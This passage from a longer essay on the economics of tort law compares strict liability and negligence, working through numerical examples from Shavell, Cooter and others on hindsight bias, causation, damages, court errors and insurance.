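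It can also be sensible to change one's estimate after an accident. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, points out that an outcome can be evidence of how risky the conduct was, and that courts handle such evidence inconsistently. Suppose a juror in the drawbridge case thinks the yearly chance of a flood is equally likely to be 5% or 15%, which averages to 10%. A flood in the first winter is three times as likely if the true figure is 15%, so she should now put three-quarters of her confidence in that figure, and her average rises to 12.5%. This puts her over the threshold, though she has made no mistake about probability. But under the law she must judge the city by what it could have known when it decided, which was before the flood. Some of the shift from 24% to 58% could come from this kind of reasoning, which is a legitimate way to estimate the risk but is unfair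 to the city.

Several remedies have worked less well than hoped. Kneer and Skoczeń had people estimate the probability before they learned the outcome, but this did not significantly reduce the effect. Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, reports more promising results from instructing jurors about hindsight early. In Kneer and Skoczeń's experiments, having an expert state what the probability had been beforehand worked best. Even that may leave a second problem, which *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* distinguishes from the first: people tend to assume that anyone who causes an accident must have been careless, whatever the odds were. An expert can also help only if there is a reliable figure to give. For a new bridge in its first winter, the only records were sixty years of data about the river.

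## How a court measures and attributes harm

A court applying strict liability doesn't have to estimate how likely an accident was before it happened. But someone still has to notice the harm and bring a claim. The court then has to attribute the harm to the defendant's activity, value it and set the damages, and the defendant needs enough money to pay them. The standard model reduces the result of this work to a single number, the 100 that an accident costs. Parts of the work require estimating probabilities or judging how somebody behaved.

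Courts mostly rely on victims to notice harm. Shavell counts this as an advantage of liability over safety regulation, because victims often know what happened without any effort by the state. A shopkeeper, for example, finds the water in his basement long before an inspector would. Victims are much less reliable when an illness appears twenty years after the exposure that caused it.

### Tracing harm to the defendant

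Under both rules, the court asks whether the harm would have happened anyway, which lawyers call the *but-for* test. To answer this, a court applying negligence imagines the same activity with the missing precaution added, while a court applying strict liability imagines that the defendant did not carry on the activity at all.

Ben-Shahar (1997), in *Causation and Forseeability*, gives an example from the legal scholar Marcel Kahan. A stadium owner should build a ten-foot fence but builds a nine-foot one, and a ball flies over it and causes damage. Under negligence, the owner should pay only if the ball crossed between nine and ten feet up, since a ten-foot fence would not have stopped a higher ball. The adjudicator therefore has to know how high the ball was when it crossed the fence, whereas under strict liability it is enough to know that the ball came from the stadium.

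The narrower question can decide a case. In *City of Piqua v. Morris* (1918), the defendant had taken too few precautions against floods, but the flood was so severe that proper precautions would not have withstood it. In *Berry v. Borough of Sugar Notch* (1899), a tree fell on a speeding streetcar. The speeding was a but-for cause, because a slower streetcar would have been somewhere else when the tree fell. But speeding doesn't make a streetcar more likely to be hit by a falling tree, and the court did not treat it as a ground for liability. Running streetcars at all does expose passengers to falling trees, so Shavell sees a drawback in excusing such coincidences under strict liability, where the operator is supposed to bear all the harm his activity adds.

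The strict liability question is usually easier, but a wrong answer can have worse consequences. In one of Shavell's examples, smoke from a factory causes $100,000 of peeling paint on nearby houses, and the sun causes another $80,000. A device that removes the smoke is worth fitting if it costs less than $100,000. If the court charges the factory for all the peeling whenever it pollutes, the factory will pay up to $180,000 for the device. If no such device is available, the factory may close even though it is worth, say, $150,000 to its owner and does $100,000 of harm.

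The same mistake matters less under negligence. Suppose the device costs $30,000 and the factory is negligent if it doesn't install one. The factory will install the device whether it would otherwise owe $100,000 or $180,000, and then it owes nothing. A court applying strict liability therefore has more reason to separate the damage caused by smoke from the damage caused by the sun, which may take a lot of chemical analysis.

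An old objection is that causation can't attribute a harm to one party at all. Ronald Coase, whose 1960 article helped start the economic analysis of law, pointed out that a collision between a driver and a cyclist requires the presence of both. Calabresi concluded that the law should treat as the cause whoever could have avoided the accident more cheaply. If courts did that, they would have to compare the costs of precautions before they could say who caused anything, and strict liability would spare them very little of the inquiry that negligence requires. In practice, the law often decides in advance by imposing strict liability on a particular activity, such as blasting. This works fairly well when the activity damages something stationary, such as a basement, but less well when both parties were moving.

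### When the cause is uncertain

Sometimes nobody can tell which of several possible causes was responsible for a harm. Traditionally, the defendant pays in full if he more likely than not caused it, and otherwise pays nothing. If several companies sell the same dangerous drug and patients can't say whose they took, a company with 20% of the market never pays, while one with 60% pays even for patients harmed by its competitors' drugs. In some cases the law instead presumes that the defendant caused the harm unless he proves otherwise, and proposals on harm from AI also include such presumptions.

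In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), which concerned the drug DES, the court instead made each manufacturer liable for a fraction of every victim's loss, in proportion to its share of the market. A company with 20% of the market pays 20% of every loss, which over many cases comes to the same amount as paying in full for the fifth of the cases it caused. The court needs sales figures, which are much easier to find than the origin of one patient's pills decades ago. But sales figures are enough only if the products are equally dangerous. Shavell notes that if two companies each have half the market and one product is twice as risky, its maker should pay two-thirds. The court therefore also needs to know the relative risks.

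Proportional damages are right in total but wrong in individual cases. Ben-Shahar reports a calculation by David Kaye for a loss of $100 that the defendant has a 40% chance of having caused. If the court dismisses the claim, as the all-or-nothing rule requires, it wrongly spares him $100 in 40% of such cases, an average error of $40. If it charges him $40, it undercharges by $60 in 40% of cases and overcharges by $40 in the other 60%, an average error of $48. This gives people who mainly want correct verdicts a reason to prefer the all-or-nothing rule, though those who mainly want injurers to face the right costs should prefer proportional damages. The all-or-nothing rule also gives victims more reason to look for the person who actually caused the harm, because they get nothing if they don't find him.

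Attributing harm is harder when several causes combine. Ben-Shahar imagines two fires, started independently, that together destroy a field. Alone, the smaller fire had a 10% chance of destroying it and the larger fire a 20% chance, but together they had a 50% chance. The separate risks add up to 30%, and the other 20 points come from the combination. Mario Rizzo and Frank Arnold proposed that each person should be liable in proportion to his own fire's separate risk plus half of the extra 20 points. Whoever set the smaller fire would pay 20/50 of the loss, or 40%, and whoever set the larger one would pay 60%.

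Critics replied that logic doesn't require an even split of the extra risk, and that a court could just as well measure how much risk each fire added to the other. The smaller fire raised the risk from 20% to 50%, and the larger one raised it from 10% to 50%. If the field is worth $100,000, the smaller fire added $30,000 of expected harm and the larger one added $40,000. Each person must be liable for the full amount he added if he is to take the right care, but these amounts total $70,000, and the expected harm from both fires is only $50,000. Dividing the actual loss therefore can't make both people liable for their full amounts, so one proposal is to charge them those amounts and give the excess to the state. Whichever method the court chooses, it needs to know the risk from each fire alone and from both together, which nobody is likely to have measured.

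In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired towards the same man at the same moment and only one of them hit him. Each was 50% likely to be responsible, so a court that required a probability above 50% would have held neither liable. This court held both liable. Ben-Shahar mentions one justification, from Ariel Porat and Alex Stein, which is that the hunter who missed still caused the uncertainty about who caused the injury.

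### Putting a value on harm

Valuation is fairly simple when the victim can replace what he lost. Arlen (1998), in *Tort Damages*, says the market price of a destroyed car or coat is full compensation because the owner can buy another. But the court may still have to judge the victim's conduct. Suppose telephone workers drop a pole through the roof of a house. The owner can spend 10 on moving his belongings out of the attic, which limits his loss to 100, or leave them in the rain and lose 150. Shavell shows that damages should be 110 either way, so that the owner has a reason to move his things and the telephone company pays only the unavoidable cost of the accident. To set damages at 110, the court has to decide what a sensible homeowner would have done.

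Injuries to people often involve losses that haven't happened yet. A court can add up the medical bills and lost wages to the date of the trial, but it has to forecast what the victim would have earned over the next thirty years and how much treatment he will need. In many countries, courts base the forecast on actuarial tables and award a lump sum. German courts prefer to compensate lost earnings with periodic payments, which continue only as long as the loss does. This lets the court observe much of what it would otherwise have to forecast, but it keeps the matter open for years.

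Pain has no market price, and legal systems differ in how much of it they count. Shavell describes French law as the most generous in the kinds of suffering it recognises and German law as more restrictive, while the largest awards are in the United States. American awards also vary a lot. In a study by David Leebron that Arlen cites, awards for pain and suffering before death averaged $83,700 in 1987 dollars. The median was $28,500, so a minority of very large awards pulled up the average.

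When a young child dies, a court may measure the parents' financial loss easily and accurately but leave out most of the harm. Courts have traditionally based the financial award on the support the parents would have received from the child in later life, which is often nothing, and they award little or nothing for grief. Shavell wonders whether such rules give toy manufacturers enough reason to prevent fatal accidents.

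A negligence court has as much difficulty valuing a life or an injury as a strict liability court, and this affects its standard of care as well as its damages. Arlen argues that a court couldn't avoid the problem by relying on custom, because it would still need to estimate the harm to know whether the custom was a good one. So uncertainty about these values is, alone, a weak argument for negligence.

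### Awards that are right on average

Fortunately, a court doesn't have to value every loss correctly to give injurers the right incentive. In Shavell's example, someone who takes no care has a 10% chance of causing an accident. If an accident happens, the loss is 100 with probability 80% and 500 with probability 20%. The average loss per accident is therefore

*0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 500 = 180*

and the expected harm from taking no care is 10% of that, or 18. Suppose that care would remove the risk altogether. It is then worth taking if it costs less than 18.

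If the court measures each loss exactly, the injurer expects to pay 18. If the court can't tell a loss of 100 from a loss of 500 but knows the average is 180, it can award that every time, and he still expects to pay 18. Individual victims get too much or too little, but he makes the same decision about care. Likewise, a court that forecasts lost earnings correctly on average doesn't need to find out what each victim would have earned.

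A court that awards average damages has to award them to every victim. Anglo-American courts follow an "eggshell skull" rule, under which an injurer pays for the whole injury even if the victim was unusually fragile. If a court reduced awards for the losses of 500 to the average of 180 but still awarded 100 for the losses of 100, the average award would fall to 116, and the injurer would expect to pay 11.6 instead of 18. Ben-Shahar explains that a court can cap damages for people with thin skulls only if it also overpays people with thick ones.

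Kaplow and Shavell (1996), in *Accuracy in the Assessment of Damages*, find that measuring harm precisely has no effect on injurers' behaviour if they can't tell beforehand how much harm they might do. *Information and the Aim of Adjudication* adds that injurers often know only the average harm and could not find out more through research, so the cost of a more precise award is wasted. A driver, for example, doesn't know whose car he will hit. But a haulier who carries explosives through a city every day knows that his accidents will be worse than average, and an award based on average harm would charge him too little. The court therefore has to know roughly what the injurer could have known before it can decide how precisely to measure the harm.

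A court can't rely on the parties to decide how precisely to measure a loss, because each side gains from evidence that moves the award in its favour, whether or not the extra accuracy is useful to anyone else. Shavell recommends using simple tables or formulas for the uncertain parts of a loss, which the parties could not dispute at trial. But someone still has to find the right average for the table, and for something like pain it isn't clear what to check the figures against.

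### Harm that escapes a lawsuit

Some injurers never pay for the harm they cause. A driver flees the scene, nobody can trace a pollutant, or the victim decides that suing would cost too much. Let *q* be the probability that someone who causes harm *h* has to pay for it. If damages are *d*, he can expect to pay *qd* for each accident. For that to equal the harm, the court must set

*d = h/q*

If the harm is $10,000 and the injurer has a 50% chance of having to pay, damages should be $20,000. If the chance is one in three, they should be $30,000.

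Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that, for deterrence purposes, a significant chance of escaping liability is ordinarily the only reason to award damages that exceed the harm. American courts, however, mostly award punitive damages because the defendant behaved maliciously or outrageously.

A court has no easy way to learn *q*, because *q* depends on cases that people never bring. Arlen reports studies in which fewer than 6% of the victims of medical negligence received compensation, and in which the authorities had a 60% chance of finding the source of a substantial oil spill. Taken at face value, these figures imply multiplying damages by more than 16 for negligent doctors and by about 1.7 for oil spills, but nobody could work out either multiplier from a single trial.

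The value of *q* may also depend on how the injurer behaved. Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, gives the example of a firm with a 1% chance of a toxic leak that would do $6 million of damage. If there is a leak, the firm has a 25% chance of having to pay. It could change its operations so that a leak would do only $5 million of damage. This would reduce expected harm from $60,000 to $50,000, so the change is worth making if it costs less than $10,000. But the authorities may be less inclined to pursue a firm that has made an effort, so suppose the change also reduces the firm's chance of having to pay to 10%.

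| | No change | Safer operations |
|---|---|---|
| Damage from a leak | $6 million | $5 million |
| Chance of having to pay | 25% | 10% |
| Damages under *h/q* | $24 million | $50 million |
| Expected payment under *h/q* | $60,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected payment if courts always multiply by four | $60,000 | $20,000 |
| Expected payment with no multiplier | $15,000 | $5,000 |

With the correct multiplier for each firm, the safer firm pays more than twice as much when it loses in court. The incentive is still exactly right, because making the change saves the firm $10,000 in expected payments. If courts always multiply by four, the firm saves $40,000 and might spend far too much on safety. With no multiplier, it also saves $10,000, but only because of the numbers in this example.

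To choose between multiplying damages by four and multiplying them by ten, the court has to find out whether the firm changed its operations. That requires investigating the firm's conduct, which strict liability was supposed to make unnecessary. Craswell observes that few if any legal systems calculate a multiplier case by case. American antitrust law, for example, triples the damages for everyone.

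### Injurers who cannot pay

An award doesn't work properly against someone who can't pay it. Suppose the injurer in the standard example, whose accidents cost 100, owns only 40. Under strict liability, he can expect to lose 6 if he takes no care (15% of 40) and 7 if he takes moderate care (the 3 he spends, plus 10% of 40), so he takes none. Even if the court valued the harm perfectly, or awarded ten times as much, he would pay at most 40 in damages. He would take moderate care only if he owned more than 60.

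Negligence does better here. A poor injurer who takes moderate care spends 3 and owes nothing, whereas he can expect to lose 6 without it. Shavell notes this advantage but also a limit to it. If the court can tell exactly which accidents moderate care would have prevented, a careless injurer owes damages for only five of every fifteen accidents. His expected loss from taking no care is then 2, which is less than the 3 he would spend on care. So a court that is better at attributing harm to the missing precaution gives a poor injurer less reason to take care.

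Large companies have the same problem with very large accidents. The owner of a nuclear power station has little financial reason to build an extra concrete shell around the reactor if the shell would matter only in a disaster that costs far more than he owns. People can also make it harder to collect damages from them by putting their property in a relative's name.

Most of the remedies Shavell lists involve another party. The law can make employers pay for harm their employees cause, require people to have a minimum amount of assets before they take up a dangerous activity, regulate the activity directly, or impose criminal penalties. An employer has more money than his employees and can often supervise their work. A regulator can order the owner to build the shell, but must then judge whether it is worth its cost.

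Some writers have proposed making firms pay for creating a risk, before any harm appears, partly because the firms may be bankrupt by the time people fall ill. If a chemical gives someone a 1% chance of an illness that would cost $500,000, the firm would pay that person $5,000 now. The court would have to estimate the probability of harm, because there would be no harm yet to measure.

### When victims can also take care

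So far, only the injurer could take precautions. The rules compare quite differently when the victim can too, as Shavell shows with an example of drivers and cyclists. In this example, an accident again costs 100.

| Driver | Cyclist | Cost of driver's care | Cost of cyclist's care | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No care | No care | 0 | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 |
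| No care | Care | 0 | 2 | 12% | 12 | 14 |
| Care | No care | 3 | 0 | 10% | 10 | 13 |
| Care | Care | 3 | 2 | 6% | 6 | 11 |

Both of them should take care, for a total cost of 11. But under strict liability the driver pays for every accident, so the cyclist gains nothing by spending 2. The driver takes care, the cyclist doesn't, and the total is 13. (The example assumes that accidents damage only bicycles. Real cyclists have other reasons to avoid being hit.)

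The usual solution is a defence of *contributory negligence*, under which a victim who took less than due care bears his own loss. A cyclist can expect to lose 10 if he is careless, so he spends the 2 on care. The driver knows he will have to compensate careful cyclists, so he spends 3 on care to reduce his expected payments from 12 to 6. The total cost, including both parties' care and the remaining expected harm, is 11.

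The court now has to decide how careful a cyclist should be, and the answer can depend on how careful drivers should be. In the table, the cyclist's care is worth taking either way, because it costs 2 and reduces expected harm by 3 if the driver is careless and by 4 if he is careful. Shavell suggests lights at night as a real precaution of this kind. If the cyclist's care cost 3.5 instead, it would be worth taking only if the driver is careful. To decide whether the cyclist was negligent, the court would then first have to work out whether drivers should take care, which requires knowing the cost of the driver's care and the accident probabilities. In general, the only thing the court doesn't need to find out is what this particular driver did.

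With only an injurer to consider, strict liability required one fact and negligence required eight. With the contributory negligence defence, strict liability requires eight: the harm, the two costs of care, the four probabilities and what the cyclist did. Negligence with the same defence requires a ninth, what the driver did. Negligence without the defence requires eight, since the court can ignore what the cyclist did. In the model, the cyclist still takes care under this rule, because a careful driver owes him nothing and he bears his own losses.

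These counts describe the worst case for strict liability. Many victims, like the owners of the flooded store in Iowa, could have done nothing useful, so the court doesn't need the longer list. And the one fact that a court doesn't have to find under strict liability may be the hardest to discover, such as how often a driver checked his mirror. But courts can't observe everything victims do either. A court is unlikely to find out how often a cyclist looked behind him, so a cyclist who knows that the driver will pay has less reason to look.

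The better rule may therefore depend on whose behaviour is harder to judge. Shavell compares microwave ovens with commercial freezers. Strict liability suits ovens because a court would struggle to decide whether the manufacturer could have designed one to leak less radiation, and users can do little about the risk. Negligence suits freezers if the manufacturer can do little more to prevent breakdowns and much depends on the shopkeeper. A court can't easily find out whether he cleans the filters, checks the coolant or keeps too much food in one freezer. But under negligence he usually bears the loss when the food spoils, so he has a reason to look after the freezer without a court having to check.

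## What mistakes and missing knowledge cost under each rule

Courts make mistakes about both harm and care, and each rule is vulnerable to different mistakes. Shavell's three-level example shows how large a mistake must be to change what an injurer does. Taking no care costs 0 and leaves a 15% chance of an accident that does 100 of harm, for a total expected cost of 15. Moderate care costs 3 and lowers the chance to 10%, for a total of 13. High care costs 6 and lowers the chance to 8%, for a total of 14, so moderate care is best.

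### When the damages are wrong

Suppose the true harm is 100, but the court awards *D* whenever an injurer is liable. Under strict liability, the injurer's expected cost is 0.15*D* with no care, 3 + 0.10*D* with moderate care, and 6 + 0.08*D* with high care.

Moderate care beats no care if the 3 it costs is less than the 0.05*D* it saves, so *D* must be more than 60. It beats high care if the extra 3 that high care costs is more than the extra 0.02*D* it saves, so *D* must be less than 150. The injurer will therefore still choose moderate care if the court undervalues the harm by less than 40% or overvalues it by less than 50%.

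Under negligence, with due care correctly set at the moderate level, an injurer expects to pay 0.15*D* if he takes no care, where *D* is the damages a court would award, and spends 3 if he takes moderate care. He therefore takes moderate care whenever *D* is more than 20, however large it is, because he then owes nothing, whether the court would have awarded 100 or 1,000.

| Damages awarded | Care under strict liability | Total cost | Care under negligence | Total cost |
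|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 15 | None | 15 |
| 40 | None | 15 | Moderate | 13 |
| 100 | Moderate | 13 | Moderate | 13 |
| 200 | High | 14 | Moderate | 13 |

Negligence tolerates more error because an injurer who takes moderate care avoids his whole expected payment. Under strict liability, he avoids only the payments for the accidents he prevents, which are five out of every fifteen.

Here *D* is the average award, because random errors in individual awards don't change what injurers expect to pay, as the University of Wisconsin's *ECON 522* course notes also explain.

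The range from 60 to 150 makes strict liability look less sensitive to errors in damages than it usually is, because the injurer has only three options. A driver can slow down by as little as one mile an hour, so if courts undervalue harm by 10%, he will drive slightly too fast under strict liability but still obey the standard under negligence. Wrong damages can also affect how much of an activity people do. If *D* is 140, an injurer under strict liability still takes moderate care, but he expects to spend 17 on an activity that costs society 13, so he will give it up if it is worth 15 to him.

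The same thresholds apply when some injurers escape. If the court values harm correctly but only a fraction *q* of injurers ever have to pay, the average payment per accident is 100*q*. Strict liability then fails in this example if fewer than 60% of harms lead to payment, and negligence fails if fewer than 20% do, unless the court multiplies damages to make up for it. With the costs and risks in this example, the 6% that Arlen reports for medical negligence would be too low for either rule, and the 60% for oil spills would be exactly on the line for strict liability. (Real doctors and shipowners face other costs and risks, so their thresholds would differ.)

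### When the standard is wrong

Now suppose the court values harm correctly but mistakenly requires high care. An injurer who takes no care expects to pay 15 in damages. Moderate care costs him 3, and he still expects to pay 10 in damages because the court will find him negligent. High care costs him 6 and frees him from liability, so he chooses it, and the total cost rises from 13 to 14. If the court instead requires no care, he takes none, and the total is 15. Under strict liability, the total stays at 13 because the court doesn't set a standard of care.

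Shavell points out that an injurer will ignore an excessive standard if it is demanding enough. The injurer is then better off paying for the accidents and choosing the optimal level of care, as he would under strict liability, which in the example costs him 13. If a court demanded a precaution that cost 12 and lowered the risk to 7%, he would take it, and the total cost would be 19. If the precaution cost 14, he would ignore it and take moderate care, for a total cost of 13. An excessive standard therefore does the most damage when it is only just worth obeying. Hindsight bias is one reason to expect courts to set standards too high.

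Negligence tolerates large errors in damages only if the court can learn the right level of care from something other than its estimate of harm, such as a safety regulation or a sensible custom. Suppose the court instead uses its mistaken estimate both to award damages and to set due care. If it puts the harm from an accident at 40, the total comes to 6 for no care and 7 for moderate care, so it will require no care. If it puts the harm at 200, it will require high care. It will require moderate care only if its estimate is between 60 and 150, the same range in which strict liability works.

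### Prices and sanctions

Cooter (1984), in *Prices and Sanctions*, gives lawmakers a rule for choosing between prices and sanctions. Strict liability works like a price, which people pay for doing something allowed, and negligence works like a sanction, which is a penalty for doing something forbidden. Under Cooter's rule, officials should set a standard and penalise violations if they know what people ought to do but can't measure the harm from doing otherwise. They should charge a price if they can measure the harm but don't know what people ought to do.

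The numbers above support this. Strict liability sets a price for harm, which has to be about right, but people then work out the right conduct for themselves. The sanction for negligence only has to be large enough to make people comply with the standard, but they will follow a mistaken standard as readily as a correct one.

The liability rule doesn't determine whether officials usually know more about the care required or the harm done. For harms that money can't make good, Cooter (1999), in *Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis*, argues that "juries find obligations more reliably than damages". A jury can be fairly confident that a driver should make sure a child wears a seat belt, but it has much less idea of what sum would compensate the parents for the child's death. The parents themselves may not be able to make sense of the question. Cooter also notes that juries'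 punitive awards had ranged from 0.1 to 410,000 times the compensatory damages, though awards meant to punish are only indirect evidence of how badly juries measure harm.

Cooter's solution is to work backwards from the standard to the damages. If *B* is the cost of a precaution that the community expects and *p* is the amount by which it reduces the probability of an accident, damages should be

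*L = B/p*

If people are expected to spend $100 on a precaution that reduces the risk of a child's death by 0.0001, the damages for a death should be $100/0.0001, or $1 million. A self-interested company would then be willing to spend up to $100 on the precaution. The court doesn't have to put a value on the child's life, but it must know how much the precaution reduces the risk.

In Shavell's example, moderate care costs 3 and reduces the risk by five percentage points, so Cooter's formula gives an award of 3/0.05, or 60. This is the lowest award at which moderate care pays for itself through the accidents it prevents. Under negligence, an award of 20 would be enough to induce moderate care if a careless injurer had to pay for all his accidents, so an award of 60 leaves a margin for error.

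The formula can't correct a bad standard. Cooter cites Kip Viscusi's finding that the cost per life saved by American regulations ranged from $100,000 for a rule on unvented space heaters to $72 billion for a 1987 rule on formaldehyde. A court that derived damages from each rule separately would reproduce these differences. Cooter hopes for uniform damages, so that firms spend the same amount to prevent a death whatever they produce. Someone would then have to decide which standard reflects the right value.

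### Random mistakes about care

An injurer often doesn't know what the court will do, though the discussion so far has assumed that he does. Shavell lists three reasons: the court may misjudge how careful he was, it may set due care at a level he didn't expect, or his attention may lapse briefly even though he is generally careful.

Random mistakes may weaken incentives by letting some careless people escape liability, but they also give careful people a reason to take more care, in case the court underestimates what they did. To illustrate, Shavell changes the high-care option so that it costs 5 and leaves a 9% chance of an accident. Moderate care is still optimal and still the legal standard.

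The court misjudges care by one level 33% of the time in each possible direction, and by two levels 5% of the time. It therefore mistakes an injurer who took no care for a careful one 38% of the time, and holds him liable in the other 62% of accidents. It wrongly holds an injurer liable 33% of the time if he took moderate care, and 5% of the time if he took high care.

| Care | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Chance of liability after an accident | Injurer's expected cost |
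|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 62% | 9.3 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 33% | 6.3 |
| High | 5 | 9% | 5% | 5.45 |

The injurer takes high care because moving up from moderate care costs him 2 and saves him 2.85 in expected damages. Only 0.33 of that saving comes from having fewer accidents, and the other 2.52 comes from being less likely to lose in court when he has one. Under strict liability, he would have no reason to spend the extra 2, because it would save him only 1 in damages.

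Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper from the US Federal Trade Commission, give the general condition for uncertainty about the standard. In the notation used for Shavell's model, let *g(x)* be the probability that a court holds an injurer liable after an accident if he spent *x* on care. He then minimises *x + g(x)p(x)h*. Starting from the optimal level *x\**, he gains from taking a little more care if

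*−g′(x\*)p(x\*)h > [1 − g(x\*)][−p′(x\*)h]*

An injurer gains from taking more care because it makes a finding of liability less likely. But he ignores part of the benefit of preventing accidents, because he might have escaped paying for them anyway. He takes too much care if the gain is larger than the ignored benefit, and too little if it is smaller.

If courts are lenient enough, their mistakes lead injurers to take too little care instead of too much. In Shavell's example, suppose the court overestimates care by one level more often but makes its other mistakes at the same rate as before. If it mistakes no care for moderate care 58.66% of the time, an injurer who takes no care expects to pay 5.45, the same as with high care. Above that rate, he takes no care. Since 58.66% is well above the 33% chance of the opposite mistake, courts could favour injurers quite a lot and still push them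 towards excessive care.

It also reverses if the verdict depends too little on what the injurer did. Suppose the court tosses a coin after every accident. The injurer's expected total is then 7.5 with no care, 8 with moderate care and 9.5 with high care. He takes no care, because care doesn't improve his chances in court. His incentives are the same as under strict liability with damages of 50, which is below the threshold of 60.

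Whether the court's mistakes lead the injurer to take too much care depends on the figures. With the original figures for high care, a cost of 6 and an 8% risk, those mistakes would make his expected cost 6.4 for high care and still 6.3 for moderate care, so he would choose moderate care. Shavell concludes that injurers generally tend to take too much care. The example shows that this is possible but doesn't prove that it happens in any particular industry.

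These mistakes also greatly narrow the range of damages that lead to the right level of care under negligence. In Shavell's modified example, the injurer chooses moderate care only if damages are between 50 and about 70. The true harm is 100, so the court would get better behaviour by awarding less than the harm. Under strict liability, any award between 60 and 200 leads to moderate care in the same example. Calfee and Craswell likewise find that if full damages would cause too much care, the best constant multiplier is less than one. In that case, the usual advice to multiply damages by one over the chance of being punished would make matters worse. To choose the right reduction, a court would need to know how often courts make mistakes.

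Uncertainty can change the kind of care people take as well as the amount. Shavell describes a doctor who listens carefully to a patient's heart after exercise. A court may not believe he did, so he also orders an electrocardiogram, which is redundant but leaves a record. Shavell cites studies of defensive medicine by Danzon and by Kessler and McClellan as evidence that doctors respond this way.

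More general evidence is scarce. In *Legal Error*, Schwartz (1998) complained that nobody had evidence of which errors courts make or how injurers respond to them, and that this lack of evidence greatly reduced the theory's practical value.

### Paying only for preventable harm

The result that mistakes lead to excessive care assumes that a negligent injurer pays for every accident he has. Marcel Kahan and Mark Grady object that he should pay only for accidents that due care would have prevented. In Kahan's example of a stadium fence, if a court wrongly demands eleven feet where ten is optimal, the owner of a ten-foot fence owes damages only for balls that the extra foot would have stopped. Because ten feet is optimal, adding the foot would cost him more than those damages, so he leaves the fence alone and pays them.

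The original three-level example gives the same result. If the court wrongly sets due care at the high level, an injurer who takes moderate care has ten accidents in every hundred, of which high care would have prevented two. He expects to pay 2 in damages, so his total cost is 5, including the 3 he spends on care. High care would cost him 6, and no care would cost him 7. He therefore takes moderate care, which is optimal, despite the mistaken standard.

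The next table gives the expected costs of an injurer who thinks the court is equally likely to set either of two standards. Each cell lists his expected costs from no care, moderate care and high care, in that order.

| Standards the court may set | If he pays for every accident | If he pays only for preventable accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or high | 15, 8, 6: takes high care | 6, 4, 6: takes moderate care |
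| None or moderate | 7.5, 3, 6: takes moderate care | 2.5, 3, 6: takes no care |

Making the injurer pay only for preventable accidents protects him from courts that demand too much care, but it also makes lenient courts more dangerous. Calfee and Craswell reach the same conclusion in their model, where uncertainty under this measure of damages can lead to too little care but never too much.

It also removes the other advantage of negligence. Even if the standard is right, moderate care now saves the injurer only the damages for five accidents in every hundred. That is worth the 3 it costs only if damages are more than 60, the same threshold as under strict liability. The rule also now fails if injurers pay for fewer than 60% of the harms they are liable for. So the low threshold of 20 comes from making careless people pay for accidents that would have happened anyway.

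Schwartz finds Kahan and Grady persuasive in principle but thinks courts may follow their approach only when it is easy. It is easy to see, for example, that the required fence would not have stopped a ball that flew above it. When a speeding driver hits someone, it may be very hard to tell whether he would have hit the same person at the legal speed, so courts often ignore the question and make him pay in full. If courts insisted on proof and had only averages to go on, a careless injurer in the example would never pay, because moderate care would have prevented only one in three of his accidents. How well negligence works therefore depends partly on how courts treat a causal question they often can't answer.

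Some writers avoid this problem by assuming that people can only comply with the law or break it. Schwartz explains that in these models, both kinds of mistake reduce compliance. People gain less from being careful if the careless sometimes escape liability and the careful sometimes lose in court. Nobody responds by taking extra care, because the models don't include that option. The assumption fits a law that requires a licence better than a standard for safe driving.

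### What injurers and customers need to know

Strict liability works only if the injurer chooses his precautions well. Moderate care costs 3 and reduces the risk of a harm of 100 by five percentage points, but he will take it only if he believes the reduction is more than three points. If he believes it is only two, he takes no care, however accurately the court measures harm.

Under negligence, an injurer needs to know much less about the risk than under strict liability. If he knows that the court requires moderate care, he only has to believe that his chance of an accident without it is more than 3%. He doesn't need to know how much moderate care helps. Lando (2020) reports in *Two Advantages of the Negligence Rule over Strict Liability* that Feess and colleagues argue that a court's standard can help injurers who don't know the right level of care. This assumes that the court knows the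 right level and that injurers have heard what the court requires. An injurer who misunderstands the standard will usually follow his own mistaken version of it. Neither rule will make an injurer careful if he treats a small risk as zero.

Companies often know more about their products than courts do, which is a good reason to leave the decision to them. Negligence can discourage them from learning more. Shavell gives the example of a drug company that has an opportunity to develop a safer substitute. If it starts looking and then stops, its records may prove that the opportunity existed, whereas a court may never find out if the company never looks. Under strict liability, the company pays for the side effects either way, so it gains nothing by avoiding the evidence.

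Customers may need more information under negligence too. In another of Shavell's examples, a product costs 10 to make. Taking care adds 2 to that cost and reduces the expected harm to customers from 9 to 3, so each unit made with care costs society 15 in total.

Under strict liability, the price in a competitive market is 15, because it includes the damages the firm expects to pay. A customer who values the product at 13 doesn't buy it, even if he has never thought about the danger. Under negligence, a careful firm owes no damages, so it charges 12. The same customer now has to add the expected harm of 3 to the price himself, and if he doesn't know about it, he buys something that costs more than it is worth to him. Someone who values the product at 17 but thinks the expected harm is 6 mistakenly doesn't buy, because he puts the total cost at 18 when it is 15.

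A firm has to know the risk fairly accurately to set the right price under strict liability. But it is probably easier for one firm to learn how often its water heaters burst than for every customer.

### What insurers need to know

Many injurers buy insurance because they would rather pay a regular premium than risk a very large loss. If an insurer pays every claim in full and can't see how careful its customer is, the customer has no reason to take care. So it may still be necessary to investigate injurers' conduct under strict liability.

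The insurer could cover only customers who take specified precautions, but it would then have to check whether they did. Or it could use a deductible, the part of each loss that the customer pays himself. In Shavell's example, a customer who cares only about average costs would find moderate care worthwhile only if the deductible were more than 60. That would leave him with most of the loss he wanted to insure against.

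Under an ideal negligence rule, an injurer who takes due care doesn't need insurance. Shavell recognised this in 1982 but didn't count it as an advantage of negligence. If it is too expensive for insurers to find out how careful someone was, it should also be too expensive for courts, which need to know this to apply the negligence rule.

One of Lando's two reasons why the costs may differ is that an insurer has to describe the forbidden conduct in advance, while a court can apply a vague standard such as reasonable care after the accident, when it can see which conduct matters. Danish law doesn't allow an insurer to refuse a claim simply because the customer was negligent, unless the negligence was gross. So the insurer has to list the particular acts it won't cover, and there may be too many to list.

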